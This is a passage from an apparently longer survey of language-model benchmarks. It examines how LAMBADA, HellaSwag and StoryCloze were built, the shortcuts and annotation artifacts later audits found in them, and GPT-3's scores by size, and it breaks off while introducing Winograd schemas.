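The text in the official LAMBADA files has been lowercased, and spaces separate punctuation marks and parts of contractions from the words around them, so that "Johanne grinned." becomes "johanne grinned ." OpenAI used a version with normal capitals and spacing, first for GPT-2 and then for GPT-3. A model trained on web pages and books has seen far more text in this normal format. Capitals also mark names, which is useful because nearly half the answers are names.

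In 2021 the developers of T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, measured how much the format and the text version affect accuracy. They had made T0 by fine-tuning an existing model, T5+LM, on many tasks written as prompts. LAMBADA was not among those tasks. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Text | Format | T5+LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | plain | 6.2 | 18.7 |
| Official | blank | – | 27.8 |
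| OpenAI's | blank | 10.7 | 40.5 |

The blank raised T0's score by 9 points, and the natural text raised it by another 13. Together they more than doubled the score, with no change to the model's weights.

These figures do not show what GPT-3 would have scored on the official text. T5+LM learned to fill in masked pieces of text before it learned to predict the next word, and it was weak at this task in any version, scoring 10.7% on OpenAI's text. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model, which is of similar size, scored 72.5% zero-shot. T0's developers suspected that part of the remaining gap arose because GPT-3 had trained on much of the test set. They left LAMBADA out of their main evaluation. Their experiment shows that two LAMBADA scores are comparable only if they were measured on the same version of the text.

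Current evaluation code gives the versions different names. In lm-eval, the documentation page *LAMBADA* lists the tasks lambada_openai, for the natural text, and lambada_standard, for the official one. Each also has a variant with "cloze" in its name, for the fill-in-the-blank format. EleutherAI's dataset *lambada_openai* contains the natural text and machine translations of it into German, Spanish, French and Italian. Older code is less clear. One open-source script calls its task "lambada" and states only in a comment that the text is OpenAI's version and that scores on it should not be compared with scores on the original.

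### The human ceiling and the need for distant context

Two people solved every LAMBADA item, but a new reader will still miss some, either because the first two got them right by luck or because the new reader writes a synonym. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* cites an estimate by Chu and colleagues that people get 86% right. If that estimate comes from the 100 passages that Chu and colleagues analyse in their paper, its margin of error is about seven points either way.

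GPT-3's few-shot score of 86.4% is level with the human estimate, but the two are not quite comparable because GPT-3 was given fifteen solved examples from the same dataset. Brown and colleagues consider the one-shot and sometimes the zero-shot setting the fairest comparison with people, and there GPT-3 was 10 to 14 points behind. On this test, however, those settings understate its ability, since the zero-shot model was not told that a single word was missing and the one-shot model had trouble recognising the format. GPT-3's true ability probably lay between its zero-shot and few-shot scores, close to a human reader's and perhaps a little below.

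LAMBADA's selection procedure ensures that the context contains at least 50 tokens and that the last sentence alone is not enough to predict the final word. It does not guarantee that a reader needs at least 50 tokens of context, although Radford and colleagues describe the test that way. The decisive clue may well be in the sentence just before the last one. Even a clue at the very beginning of an average passage is only about 75 words and punctuation marks away, which is under 4% of what fits in GPT-3's context window. A high score shows that a model can use information from a few sentences back, but it is not evidence that the model can do the same over whole chapters.

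Within that short range, models do seem to go wrong by neglecting the earlier text. *Coherence boosting* (2021) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3 give too much weight to the words just before the gap, though larger models do so less. Its remedy is to run the model twice, once on the whole passage and once on only the last few words, and to score each candidate as follows:

score(*w*) = P(*w* | whole passage) × [P(*w* | whole passage) / P(*w* | last few words)]^α

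When α is zero, this is the model's ordinary prediction. A larger α favours words that the earlier text makes more likely. In the pregnancy item, "drink" is a fair guess after "to have a" alone, but the whole conversation makes it less likely, so its score falls. The score of "miscarriage" rises because the conversation makes it more likely. The method improved results on several zero-shot tasks without further training, so the models had information from the earlier text that their ordinary predictions did not fully use. This supports the view that LAMBADA measures what it was designed to measure, at least over a few sentences. It also gives a reason, besides better knowledge of English, why accuracy rises with model size.

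### LAMBADA in 2026

Researchers still report LAMBADA scores, mostly for small models and for models trained only to continue text. Wizwand's *word prediction* leaderboard page was still adding LAMBADA results in 2026, and its entries include the 1.5-billion-parameter Hymba. The best scores it lists are 71.4% on the OpenAI version of the test and 65.57% on the standard version. These may belong to different models, so the gap between them does not measure how much the choice of version affects scores.

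Two much older models lead Wizwand's general LAMBADA lists. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG (2021) scored 87.15% and Google's PaLM 2-L (2023) scored 86.9%, both less than a point above GPT-3. Such lists omit some results, so higher scores may exist. But we would expect scores to cluster at 86 to 87% if even a careful reader would miss about one answer in seven. Above that level, further gains could as easily come from knowing the books as from reading the passages better.

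The scoring rules also continue to cause confusion. According to an October 2026 note in LLM Reference, a database of model scores, the original table does not make clear whether the 60.1% for GPT-2's second-largest version was calculated with the stop-word filter, which raised the largest version's score by more than ten points.

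## HellaSwag: choosing among endings written to fool a model

Four simple language models filtered easy passages out of LAMBADA. A model played a larger role in HellaSwag, where BERT, then one of the strongest available, selected the wrong answers. Whether GPT-3's score of 79.3% is evidence of common sense depends mostly on what those wrong answers are like.

### The test that HellaSwag replaced

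HellaSwag is the successor to *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which gave models a video caption and four candidates for the next one, three of them written by a language model. The researchers used a model for the wrong answers because people tend to leave telltale patterns in the ones they write. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best early model 59%, but Google's BERT soon passed 86%.

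To find out how BERT had done it, Zellers and colleagues then fine-tuned and tested the model on versions of SWAG with parts of each item missing or scrambled.

| What BERT was given | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, words in random order | 60.4 |

Even without the caption and with the words of each ending shuffled, BERT scored higher than the best earlier model had on intact items. There was no situation left to reason about, so BERT must have learned which words the machine used more or less often than people do.

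The main problem was the model that wrote the wrong endings. When the researchers selected new wrong endings from the same model, this time with BERT as the judge, BERT still picked the true ending about 75% of the time. When GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to chance.

### Building the items

For HellaSwag the researchers kept one of SWAG's sources, the ActivityNet video captions, which come with an activity label such as "making a cake". They added 80,000 passages from WikiHow, each with the text that follows it. GPT, fine-tuned on each source, wrote the distractors by drawing words at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers then ran adversarial filtering, which keeps the distractors that a chosen model fails to reject:

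1. GPT writes a large pool of wrong endings for each context, and the program assigns some of them to it (nine for ActivityNet, five for WikiHow).
2. The program splits the contexts at random into a part for training (80%) and a part for testing (20%).
3. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of BERT-Large on the training part to tell the true ending from three wrong ones.
4. In the testing part, it replaces the wrong endings that BERT easily rejects with others from the pool.
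5. It returns to step 2 with a new random split, and stops when BERT's accuracy no longer falls.

Splitting the data anew in each round lets the filter reach all the items. It also prevents a model from doing well simply by training on one part of the finished dataset and being tested on another.

The researchers settled on two-sentence endings as a compromise. On WikiHow, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect, but they also made the mistakes more obvious to people.

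Filtering also keeps some wrong endings that fool BERT because they are good endings. Before humans checked the endings, people got only 60% of the ActivityNet items right, compared with 93.5% of the WikiHow items. Crowd workers therefore looked at six endings per context, one true and five machine-written, and the researchers replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic. They kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the true ending.

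These checks raised human accuracy on ActivityNet to 94%, but they also undid part of the filtering. BERT scored 25.5% on the ActivityNet items before the checks and 51.7% on the final test set.

The human score of 95.6% is the accuracy of a majority vote on 400 items, half from each source. Five workers answered each item. A single careful reader would probably score somewhat lower.

### What "adversarial" guarantees

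Adversarial filtering makes the items hard for one particular model, trained in one particular way. Zellers and colleagues found that the items were also hard for other models of the day. A system that had scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3% on HellaSwag, and the first GPT got 41.7%. BERT-Large still did best, with 47.3%, even though it was the model used as the filter. But none of the other models was clearly stronger than BERT-Large.

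To see how a stronger model might do, the researchers filtered the WikiHow items with BERT-Base and then tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. It scored 63%, and they concluded that a stronger model would do better but would not solve the test. Extrapolating from the models they had, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours of training unless algorithms or hardware improved.

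The first big jump on the test-set leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues was from BERT-Large's 47.3% on 19 May 2019 to 85.2% on 25 July, scored by RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT. GPT-4's base model reached 95.3% in March 2023, with ten demonstrations. The leaderboard also gives separate accuracies for HellaSwag's two sources.

| Test-taker | ActivityNet (%) | WikiHow (%) |
|---|---|---|
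| BERT-Large | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 base | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.5 |

WikiHow items were harder than ActivityNet items for BERT but much easier for its successors, as they had always been for people. WikiHow endings average 41 tokens, compared with 13 for ActivityNet, so there was about three times as much text in which GPT could make mistakes. Better models caught mistakes that BERT missed. The low scores of 2019 therefore partly reflect BERT's limitations and do not show that the items require deep reasoning.

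The way the distractors were generated also complicates GPT-3's result. GPT sampled them from its own probabilities, so they consist of text to which it assigned fairly high probability. A better language model gives less probability to GPT's characteristic mistakes. Under likelihood scoring, it would therefore score higher on HellaSwag even if it used the context no better than GPT did.

GPT-3, however, was not fine-tuned on these endings and so could not learn their quirks that way. Any shortcuts it used were therefore more general, such as choosing fluent and coherent text over garbled text.

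### GPT-3's scores by size

These are the accuracies of OpenAI's eight models on HellaSwag's validation set, in per cent.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| 350 million | 43.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| 760 million | about 51 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 54.7 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.8 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
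| 13 billion | 70.9 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| 175 billion | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

Model size accounts for almost all the variation. Increasing it from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters removed about a third of the errors, 13 billion removed another third of those left, and 175 billion removed just over a quarter of the rest. Accuracy shows no sign of leveling off in this range.

Demonstrations made almost no difference. The few-shot score stayed within about half a point of the zero-shot score at every size, and the largest model's 0.4-point gain is no bigger than the standard error of a score on 10,042 items. A single demonstration lowered the score slightly at every size. The lack of benefit makes sense because HellaSwag, unlike LAMBADA, has no unstated rule for the model to learn from demonstrations.

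OpenAI cited a score of 75.4% for a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matches the leaderboard entry for Grover-Mega, from the University of Washington. Grover-Mega is a weak representative of fine-tuning, since RoBERTa scored ten points higher on the same day, and its large version has only about 355 million parameters. ALUM, the record holder at 85.6%, was 0.4 points ahead of RoBERTa. GPT-3 was about six points behind both, though it is hundreds of times their size.

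RoBERTa and ALUM had both trained on HellaSwag items, so that gap does not mean that they had more common sense. Training on one test's items transfers poorly even to a similar test. BERT-Large scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned it on SWAG, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow items, which had no counterpart in SWAG, it scored 28%, barely above chance.

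### Faults in the items

A HellaSwag score could mislead even if no model had trained on the dataset, because many items are badly written. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, published an early audit in December 2022. Workers examined 300 random validation items and counted an item as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the official one, or if they could reject a wrong ending without reading the context. They found 107 faulty items, or 36%.

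In one HellaSwag question, people are playing lacrosse on a large green field. The official ending has the men running "side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score". Another ending, marked wrong, has them "in a field running around playing lacrosse", which fits at least as well and has no typo. A third has them "watching int lacrosse playing", which a reader can reject without knowing anything about the scene.

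*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) reported a later, larger audit. It used a language model to label all 10,042 items in the validation set, on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3. The first version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 2026 revision used Gemini 2.5 Flash with new instructions and compared its labels with those of two human annotators on 100 items. The table gives the percentage of items with each fault.

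| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the distractors | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Nonsensical or implausible distractors | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Several correct options | 21.1 | 8.0 |

The two rounds agree closely only on implausible distractors, but people disagree about which distractors are implausible, so the true share depends on how strict the reader is. Gemini had to mark a distractor as implausible if it was garbled or incoherent in itself, whatever the context. The two annotators gave the same answer on only 40% of the items, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. Surge AI's workers applied a similar criterion and flagged 36% of items for their two faults combined, less than half of Gemini's figure for this fault alone.

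The 8.0% for several correct options is also uncertain. When the annotators listed other endings that fitted equally well, their lists overlapped by only 7%, and Chizhov and colleagues left the category out of their further analysis as too subjective. In one item from their prompt, a man is sitting on a roof, and the official answer is that he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether "is ripping level tiles off" fits equally well.

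The annotators' answers also give rough support to the suspicion that one person would normally score below the human ceiling of 95.6%. They chose the same best ending on 86 of the 100 items, so at least one of them differed from the official answer on each of the other 14, and their average accuracy cannot have been above 93%.

Faults affect scores in opposite directions. A second correct ending or a garbled official one lowers the score of a model that understands the scene, while a garbled distractor raises the score of one that does not. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 84% overall but 59% where the official ending was incoherent. Where Gemini had flagged an implausible distractor, it scored 86%. Since Gemini flagged 85.1% of the items, Qwen's accuracy *x* on the remaining 14.9% follows from

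0.84 = 0.851 × 0.86 + 0.149 × *x*

which gives about 73%, with a margin of six points because the published figures are rounded. Implausible distractors thus seem to make an item noticeably easier. Part of the difference probably comes from the source, though. ActivityNet has fewer implausible distractors than WikiHow, going by Claude's labels, and its items are harder for current models anyway.

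### Answering without the question

Labels from a model or a person can show that an item looks bad, but not whether models exploit the fault. Chizhov and colleagues checked this with an answer-only test, which removed the activity label and the context from every item and left only the four endings and any opening words of the sentence they complete. They then compared each model's choices with and without the context.

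The test addresses construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. HellaSwag is supposed to measure whether a model can work out what happens next in a situation. Without the situation, a model should have little basis for choosing an ending, and its score should fall to around 25%.

On average, the models gave the same answer with and without the context on 68% of the items. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. They therefore argued that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common-sense reasoning and that nobody should use it in its current state.

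The agreement figure alone does not show how much a model relies on the context, but the paper breaks it down further. With likelihood scoring, Qwen 2.5 32B had the following results:

- right both with and without the context: 60%
- right only with the context: 24%
- right only without the context: 2%
- the same wrong answer both times: 12%
- two different wrong answers: 3%

(The rounded shares add up to 101.) Qwen's accuracy is therefore 60 + 24 = 84% with the context and 60 + 2 = 62% without it. The same sums for three other models give the percentages below. The last column shows the share of items missed without the context that the model got right with it.

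| Model | With context | Endings only | Difference | Misses corrected by the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B version) | 42 | 32 | 10 | about 24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 15 | about 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 | 22 | about 62 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 22 | about 67 |

Shortcuts could account for much of these scores. Qwen's 62% without the context is 37 points above chance, and its full score is 59 points above chance, so it gets nearly two thirds of its above-chance score without the context. All ten models in the audit chose correctly without the context on the same 18% of items, which would practically never happen if they were guessing independently. Leaked answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the models repeated many of their wrong answers too.

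But the context still adds 22 points for Qwen, and the 68% figure understates its importance. Suppose a model used the context perfectly and got every item right with it, but only 62% right without it. It would give the same answer both times on 62% of the items. A high rate of agreement can mean that the context and the quality of the endings favor the same answer, as they should when a person wrote the right ending and GPT wrote the others.

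The last column of the table better shows whether a model uses the context, because it covers only items the model got wrong when given the endings alone. With the context added, the weakest model got about a quarter of these items right and the strongest about two thirds. Stronger models therefore seem better at what HellaSwag was meant to measure, as well as at spotting bad text.

Shortcuts and common sense also overlap. Zellers and colleagues discuss a WikiHow item with a distractor that tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A model could reject it without the context, but only with some knowledge of traffic lights. The answer-only score therefore includes some knowledge of the world, along with grammar and style, but it cannot include the ability to connect an ending with the events before it.

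### What this implies for GPT-3

The audit did not include GPT-3 among its ten models, so GPT-3's score on the endings alone is unknown. It can be roughly estimated, because the audit scored most of its models much as OpenAI had scored GPT-3, by the average likelihood of each ending's tokens. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% with the context and 47% without it, and Qwen scored 84% with the context and 62% without it. If GPT-3, which scored 79% with the context, fell on a straight line between these two models, it would have scored about 59% on the endings alone.

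This lowers the estimate of how often GPT-3 used the ability that HellaSwag is meant to measure. The earlier estimate of 72% assumed that a model that does not understand the scene would score 25%, the rate for blind guessing. If such a model would instead score 59%, GPT-3's few-shot score gives (79.3 − 59)/(100 − 59), or about 50%. This estimate is only as reliable as the interpolation behind it, and it counts all knowledge used to reject an absurd ending as a shortcut. Still, it suggests that GPT-3 often used the context and that its raw score makes this ability look stronger than it was.

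Per-token scoring does not fully remove the effect of length. Chizhov and colleagues found that longer endings tend to have a higher average log-probability per token. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of items right when the true ending was the longest, but 59% when a wrong ending was. Scores based on total log-probability or on length in bytes also varied with length.

The bias probably has little effect on the overall score. Llama's accuracy on all items was 62%. For 59% and 72% to average out to that, the true ending must be the longest in roughly a quarter of the items, as it would be by chance. Length therefore influences which items a model gets right more than how many. It could still distort a comparison between two models if one is more sensitive to length.

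Another way to test whether a model understands a scene is to vary the questions about it. *HellaSwag-Pro* uses seven types of variation on the original questions to build 11,200 items in English and Chinese, and finds the 41 models it tests "far from robust". A model that understood the scene should be able to handle a change in how the question is asked, so this result supports the view that ordinary HellaSwag scores overstate models' understanding.

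### GoldenSwag and HellaSwag in 2026

With the first version of their audit, Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 items, or 15.2% of the validation set. They removed items with language errors in the context or any ending, items with nonsense in the context or the official ending, and items with several good answers or none. They also removed items whose endings differed greatly in length, and those that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context.

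On GoldenSwag the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones lower, so it separates strong models from weak ones more clearly. The smaller models' answer-only scores fell below 25%, partly because the researchers had discarded items that these same models could answer without the context. This is adversarial filtering again, and it has the same limitation, since a new model may find shortcuts that the ten did not. The researchers acknowledge in the revised paper that HellaSwag still provides some useful signal and that strict filtering would leave mostly WikiHow items.

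The strongest models have little room left to improve on HellaSwag. GPT-4's base model came within 0.3 points of the human panel in 2023, and at that level much of the remaining error may come from faulty items. The official leaderboard stopped accepting entries in November 2024, with a note that most people had always used the validation set anyway.

HellaSwag is still commonly used in developing smaller models. It has over 10,000 validation items and also suits models that cannot yet follow instructions. The revised audit lists Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 among the recent models tested on it. Results can be very unstable when models write out their answers. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment in which OLMo's HellaSwag score ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt.

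A model that gets 62% of the answers right without seeing the questions is using some heuristics that work. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still describes HellaSwag as a staple test of common sense that "resists shallow heuristics" by construction. That was a fair description of how BERT performed in 2019.

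## StoryCloze: choosing the right ending of a five-sentence story

People wrote both endings of every StoryCloze item, so the test contains none of the garbled machine text that helps models on HellaSwag. But people also leave clues when they write a wrong ending on purpose. Three years before GPT-3, researchers found that a simple program could pick the right ending 72% of the time without reading the story.

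### Writing the stories and endings

Mostafazadeh and colleagues began by paying 932 crowd workers to write realistic stories about everyday life. The workers could choose any subject, but each story had to have five sentences of at most 70 characters each, with a clear beginning, a clear end, and something happening in between. The researchers wanted stories in which one event leads to the next, and the short format left little room for anything else. The collection, ROCStories, had 49,255 stories in 2016 and later grew to about 100,000.

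To see how closely the events were linked, the researchers shuffled the sentences of some stories and asked workers to put them back in order. The workers restored the exact order in 82% of attempts for 50 random stories and in 95% for 50 stories by the best writers. The best writers' stories rarely contained words such as "first" or "then", so the workers must have relied on their knowledge of how people usually tell stories and how events follow one another. For example, someone loses a phone before searching for it. StoryCloze is meant to measure this knowledge of causes and sequences.

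For the test, the researchers took 13,500 of the stories, removed the last sentence of each, and had a worker write two new endings, one right and one wrong. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own. Three workers then rated both complete stories on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers kept an item only if all three gave a 1 to the story with the right ending and a 0 to the other. That left 3,742 items, or 28%, split evenly into a validation set and a test set.

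In one item, Tom and Sheryl have been together for two years. At a carnival he wins her stuffed bears, and when they reach the Ferris wheel he gets down on one knee. In the right ending Tom asks Sheryl to marry him, and in the wrong one he wipes mud off his boot. A man on one knee might well wipe his boot, so a reader can reject that ending only by knowing what kneeling in front of a partner usually means.

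Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried nine methods, and the best, a neural network trained on ROCStories, scored 58.5%. Choosing the ending that shared more words with the story scored 49.4%, and matching the tone of the story's last sentence scored 52.2%. They concluded that shallow techniques could not solve the test. However, none of their methods had been trained on labelled examples of wrong endings.

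### What the endings give away

In the item about Bob and the cashier, Bob feels grateful as he drives home, so the right ending is "Bob believed that there were good people in the world" and the wrong one is "Bob contemplated how unfriendly the world was". A reader who saw only the endings might still favor the right one because it is longer and more cheerful, and right endings in StoryCloze are on average slightly longer and more positive than wrong ones.

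Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, measured how well a program could pick the right ending from such traces. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an ending and converts the total into a probability that the ending is right. The features were the ending's length, its sequences of four characters, and its sequences of up to five words, in which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were replaced by their part of speech. ROCStories contains no wrong endings, so they trained the classifier on the validation set. Many other systems were also trained on that set, according to *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018).

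The classifier was right 64.5% of the time when it judged each ending separately, and 72.4% of the time when it chose the more probable of the two endings in each item. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun. Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and infinitives, and more often ended with a past-tense verb. Each cue is weak on its own. For example, both of Bob's endings begin with his name, and only the right one ends with a common noun ("world").

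Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the same person write both endings of an item. But Schwartz and colleagues argue that the same person writes differently when asked for an incoherent ending, and they note that deceptive writing also has fewer pronouns and more negative words. Their classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, an older test of cause and effect whose writers were told to be brief and avoid names and slang. COPA is also smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Individual writers' habits may have contributed to the cues in StoryCloze, since one worker wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 pairs of endings and the random split probably put that worker's items in both halves.

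Other groups found the same weakness. A neural network by Cai, Tu and Gimpel scored 72.5% using only the endings. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) found that features of the endings worked well, but features measuring an ending's similarity to the story worked poorly.

### Version 1.5

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to repair the test. They first built their own classifier that saw only the endings, and it scored 71.5%. It scored 69.7% using only word sequences, but 50.3% using only length, sentiment and grammatical complexity. The 50.3% is surprisingly low, because they also found a highly significant difference in average sentiment between right and wrong endings, which should have raised the score by several points. They noticed that "not" and "pizza" were both more common in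 wrong endings, "pizza" perhaps because it comes quickly to mind when a writer needs a wrong object.

They then collected 5,000 new stories and compared two ways of producing wrong endings. The first kept the 2016 procedure but told workers to keep both endings on the same subject, in a similar tone and within two words of each other in length. The ending-only classifier still scored 70.9%, so these instructions hardly helped. The second used the storyteller's own fifth sentence as the right ending. Another worker made the wrong ending by changing that sentence until the story no longer made sense, without simply inserting "not" or changing the length by more than three words. This method lowered the classifier's score slightly further, to 69.5%, and became the basis of version 1.5, which has 3,142 items after human checks.

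The table gives accuracies in per cent on the two test sets.

| System | Reads the story | 2016 version | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending-only classifier (Sharma and colleagues) | no | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Best earlier system, using events, sentiment and topic | yes | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| Ending whose words are most similar to the story's | yes | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| People | yes | 100 | 100 |

The best earlier system did worse on version 1.5 than a classifier that saw only the endings. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system had relied on biases in the endings. Version 1.5 removed only some of these biases, since the ending-only classifier still scored 14 points above chance. It may also have introduced a new shortcut, because comparing the words of the ending with those of the story worked better than before, possibly because workers who changed an ending added words unrelated to the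 story.

The new version was hard to find at first. In August 2018, rspeer (2018), a user of the test's competition site, reported in *Where is Story Cloze Test 1.5?* that the page named in the paper did not mention it. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the 2016 version.

### GPT-3's scores by size

These are the accuracies of OpenAI's eight models on the 2016 test set, in per cent.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
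|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| 350 million | 68.5 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| 760 million | about 72 | 72.3 | 73.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.4 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 77.2 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 77.7 | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| 13 billion | 79.5 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| 175 billion | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 improved on earlier zero-shot results by roughly 10 points. It still scored 4.1 points below the fine-tuned record. GPT-3 got about 230 of the 1,871 items wrong, roughly 50% more than the record holder, which missed about 153.

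OpenAI's models with up to 760 million parameters did no better zero-shot than a classifier that read only the endings. The largest model beat that classifier by about 11 points zero-shot and 15 points few-shot, so it must have had some other source of information.

Several demonstrations helped more as the models grew. They lowered the smallest model's score by one point, which is within chance variation, and raised the largest model's by 4.5 points. They barely changed HellaSwag scores. One possible reason for the difference is that StoryCloze, like LAMBADA, has an unstated rule, which is that the next sentence has to end the story. Without demonstrations, a model may favour a sentence that continues the action over one that sums it up, such as Bob's thought about good people. The demonstrations also included dozens of right endings written by the same group of crowd workers, so a model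 could have picked up their style.

### Style cues and probable endings

The ending-only classifiers had learned how right endings differ from wrong ones by training on about 1,700 labelled pairs. GPT-3 had no such training, so the style cues could help it only if they also made the right endings more probable as English.

Schwartz and colleagues compared StoryCloze's right and wrong endings with the fifth sentences that storytellers had written for their own stories. The storytellers' sentences were the longest, used "and" the most, and began with a name the least. Wrong endings differed most from them on all three measures, and right endings fell in between. A language model trained on ordinary stories might therefore slightly prefer right endings for their style alone.

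An experiment in the same paper suggests that this advantage was small, at least for an early language model. Schwartz and colleagues trained an LSTM on ROCStories and scored the endings in two ways. The logarithm of an ending's probability has two parts:

log P(ending | story) = log P(ending) + log [P(ending | story) / P(ending)]

Choosing by the second part alone, a ratio much like the one OpenAI used for ARC, gave 67.7% accuracy, but choosing by the sum of both parts gave only 55%. Accuracy would not have dropped this much if the right endings had been clearly more probable in themselves. The first part mostly added noise, such as a penalty for any ending with a rare word.

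The result may not carry over exactly to GPT-3, which was a far better model and whose scores OpenAI averaged per token. An answer-only test, like the one later run on HellaSwag, would show how much GPT-3 gained from the endings. Without one, we can still put rough limits on how often it used the story. The earlier estimate of about 75% of the items assumed that a model that ignores the story scores 50%. If such a model scores 72.4%, as the trained classifier did, the estimate falls to (87.7 − 72.4)/(100 − 72.4), or about 55%. The true figure is probably between the two, and closer to 75%, because GPT-3 lacked the labelled wrong endings that the classifier had learned from.

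Adding style features to the LSTM raised its score from 67.7% to 75.2%. A fine-tuned model can learn the same cues from the validation set, so style alone could account for the 4.1 points by which GPT-3 trailed the fine-tuned record.

### T0 and the multilingual version

By 2021 a much smaller model had passed both GPT-3 and the fine-tuned record. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) tested the 11-billion-parameter T0 on the 2016 version. Its median accuracy over several prompts was 94.7%, although its fine-tuning included no StoryCloze items. Before that fine-tuning, the model had scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. A variant trained on more tasks reached 97.3%.

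T0 was fine-tuned on many other multiple-choice tests, some about everyday situations, so unlike GPT-3 it had practice in choosing among written options. If people write wrong answers in a similar way across tests, T0 could also have learned style cues from those tests and applied them to StoryCloze. Leakage of test items into the pretraining text is an unlikely explanation, since Webson and colleagues found matches for only three of 1,871 items.

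StoryCloze also has a multilingual version, XStoryCloze. For *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) had professionals translate the 2016 validation set into ten languages, including Spanish, Arabic, Swahili and Burmese. They compared OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with XGLM, their own model trained on 30 languages. They also tested their replica of that GPT-3 model on the stories machine-translated back into English. These are the zero-shot accuracies, in per cent.

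| Method | Original English | Average of the ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 53.3 |
| XGLM, 7.5 billion parameters | 75.0 | 64.5 |
| Machine translation into English, then the GPT-3 replica | 81.2 | 71.7 |

GPT-3 was at chance in Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Burmese, of which it had seen little text. The back-translated stories also offer some evidence about shortcuts in English. Translating a story twice removes many subtle wording cues, though not negation or tone, and introduces errors. The replica still kept about 70% of its margin over chance on these stories, so most of that margin did not depend on the exact English wording of the endings.

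Lin and colleagues warn that translated tests can overstate how well models transfer skills between languages, and they recommend collecting items in each language directly. Researchers have nonetheless used XStoryCloze to compare small multilingual models, which still do poorly on it. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023), the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM averaged 56.5% in the ten languages. Its average fell to 55.9% when it first translated the stories into English itself, and rose to 60.7% when a separate system translated them. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) reports that demonstrations lowered the same model's English score from 63.1% to 58.2%, whereas they had raised the largest GPT-3's score.

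## Winograd schemas: working out what a pronoun refers to

Both candidate answers to a Winograd schema appear in the sentence itself, and each sentence has a twin in which the other candidate is correct. The schemas therefore need no specially written wrong answers, which in StoryCloze contained clues left by their writers. This design makes Winograd the most carefully controlled of the four tests, but two of its creators later concluded that machines had beaten it without acquiring common sense.

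### The conditions for a schema

The format goes back to an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs. It would replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan and colleagues list six conditions that a pair must meet:

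1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words, the "special" words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. People naturally choose a different referent in each.
4. The kind of thing a word can describe does not settle the matter. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails, because pills cannot be pregnant.
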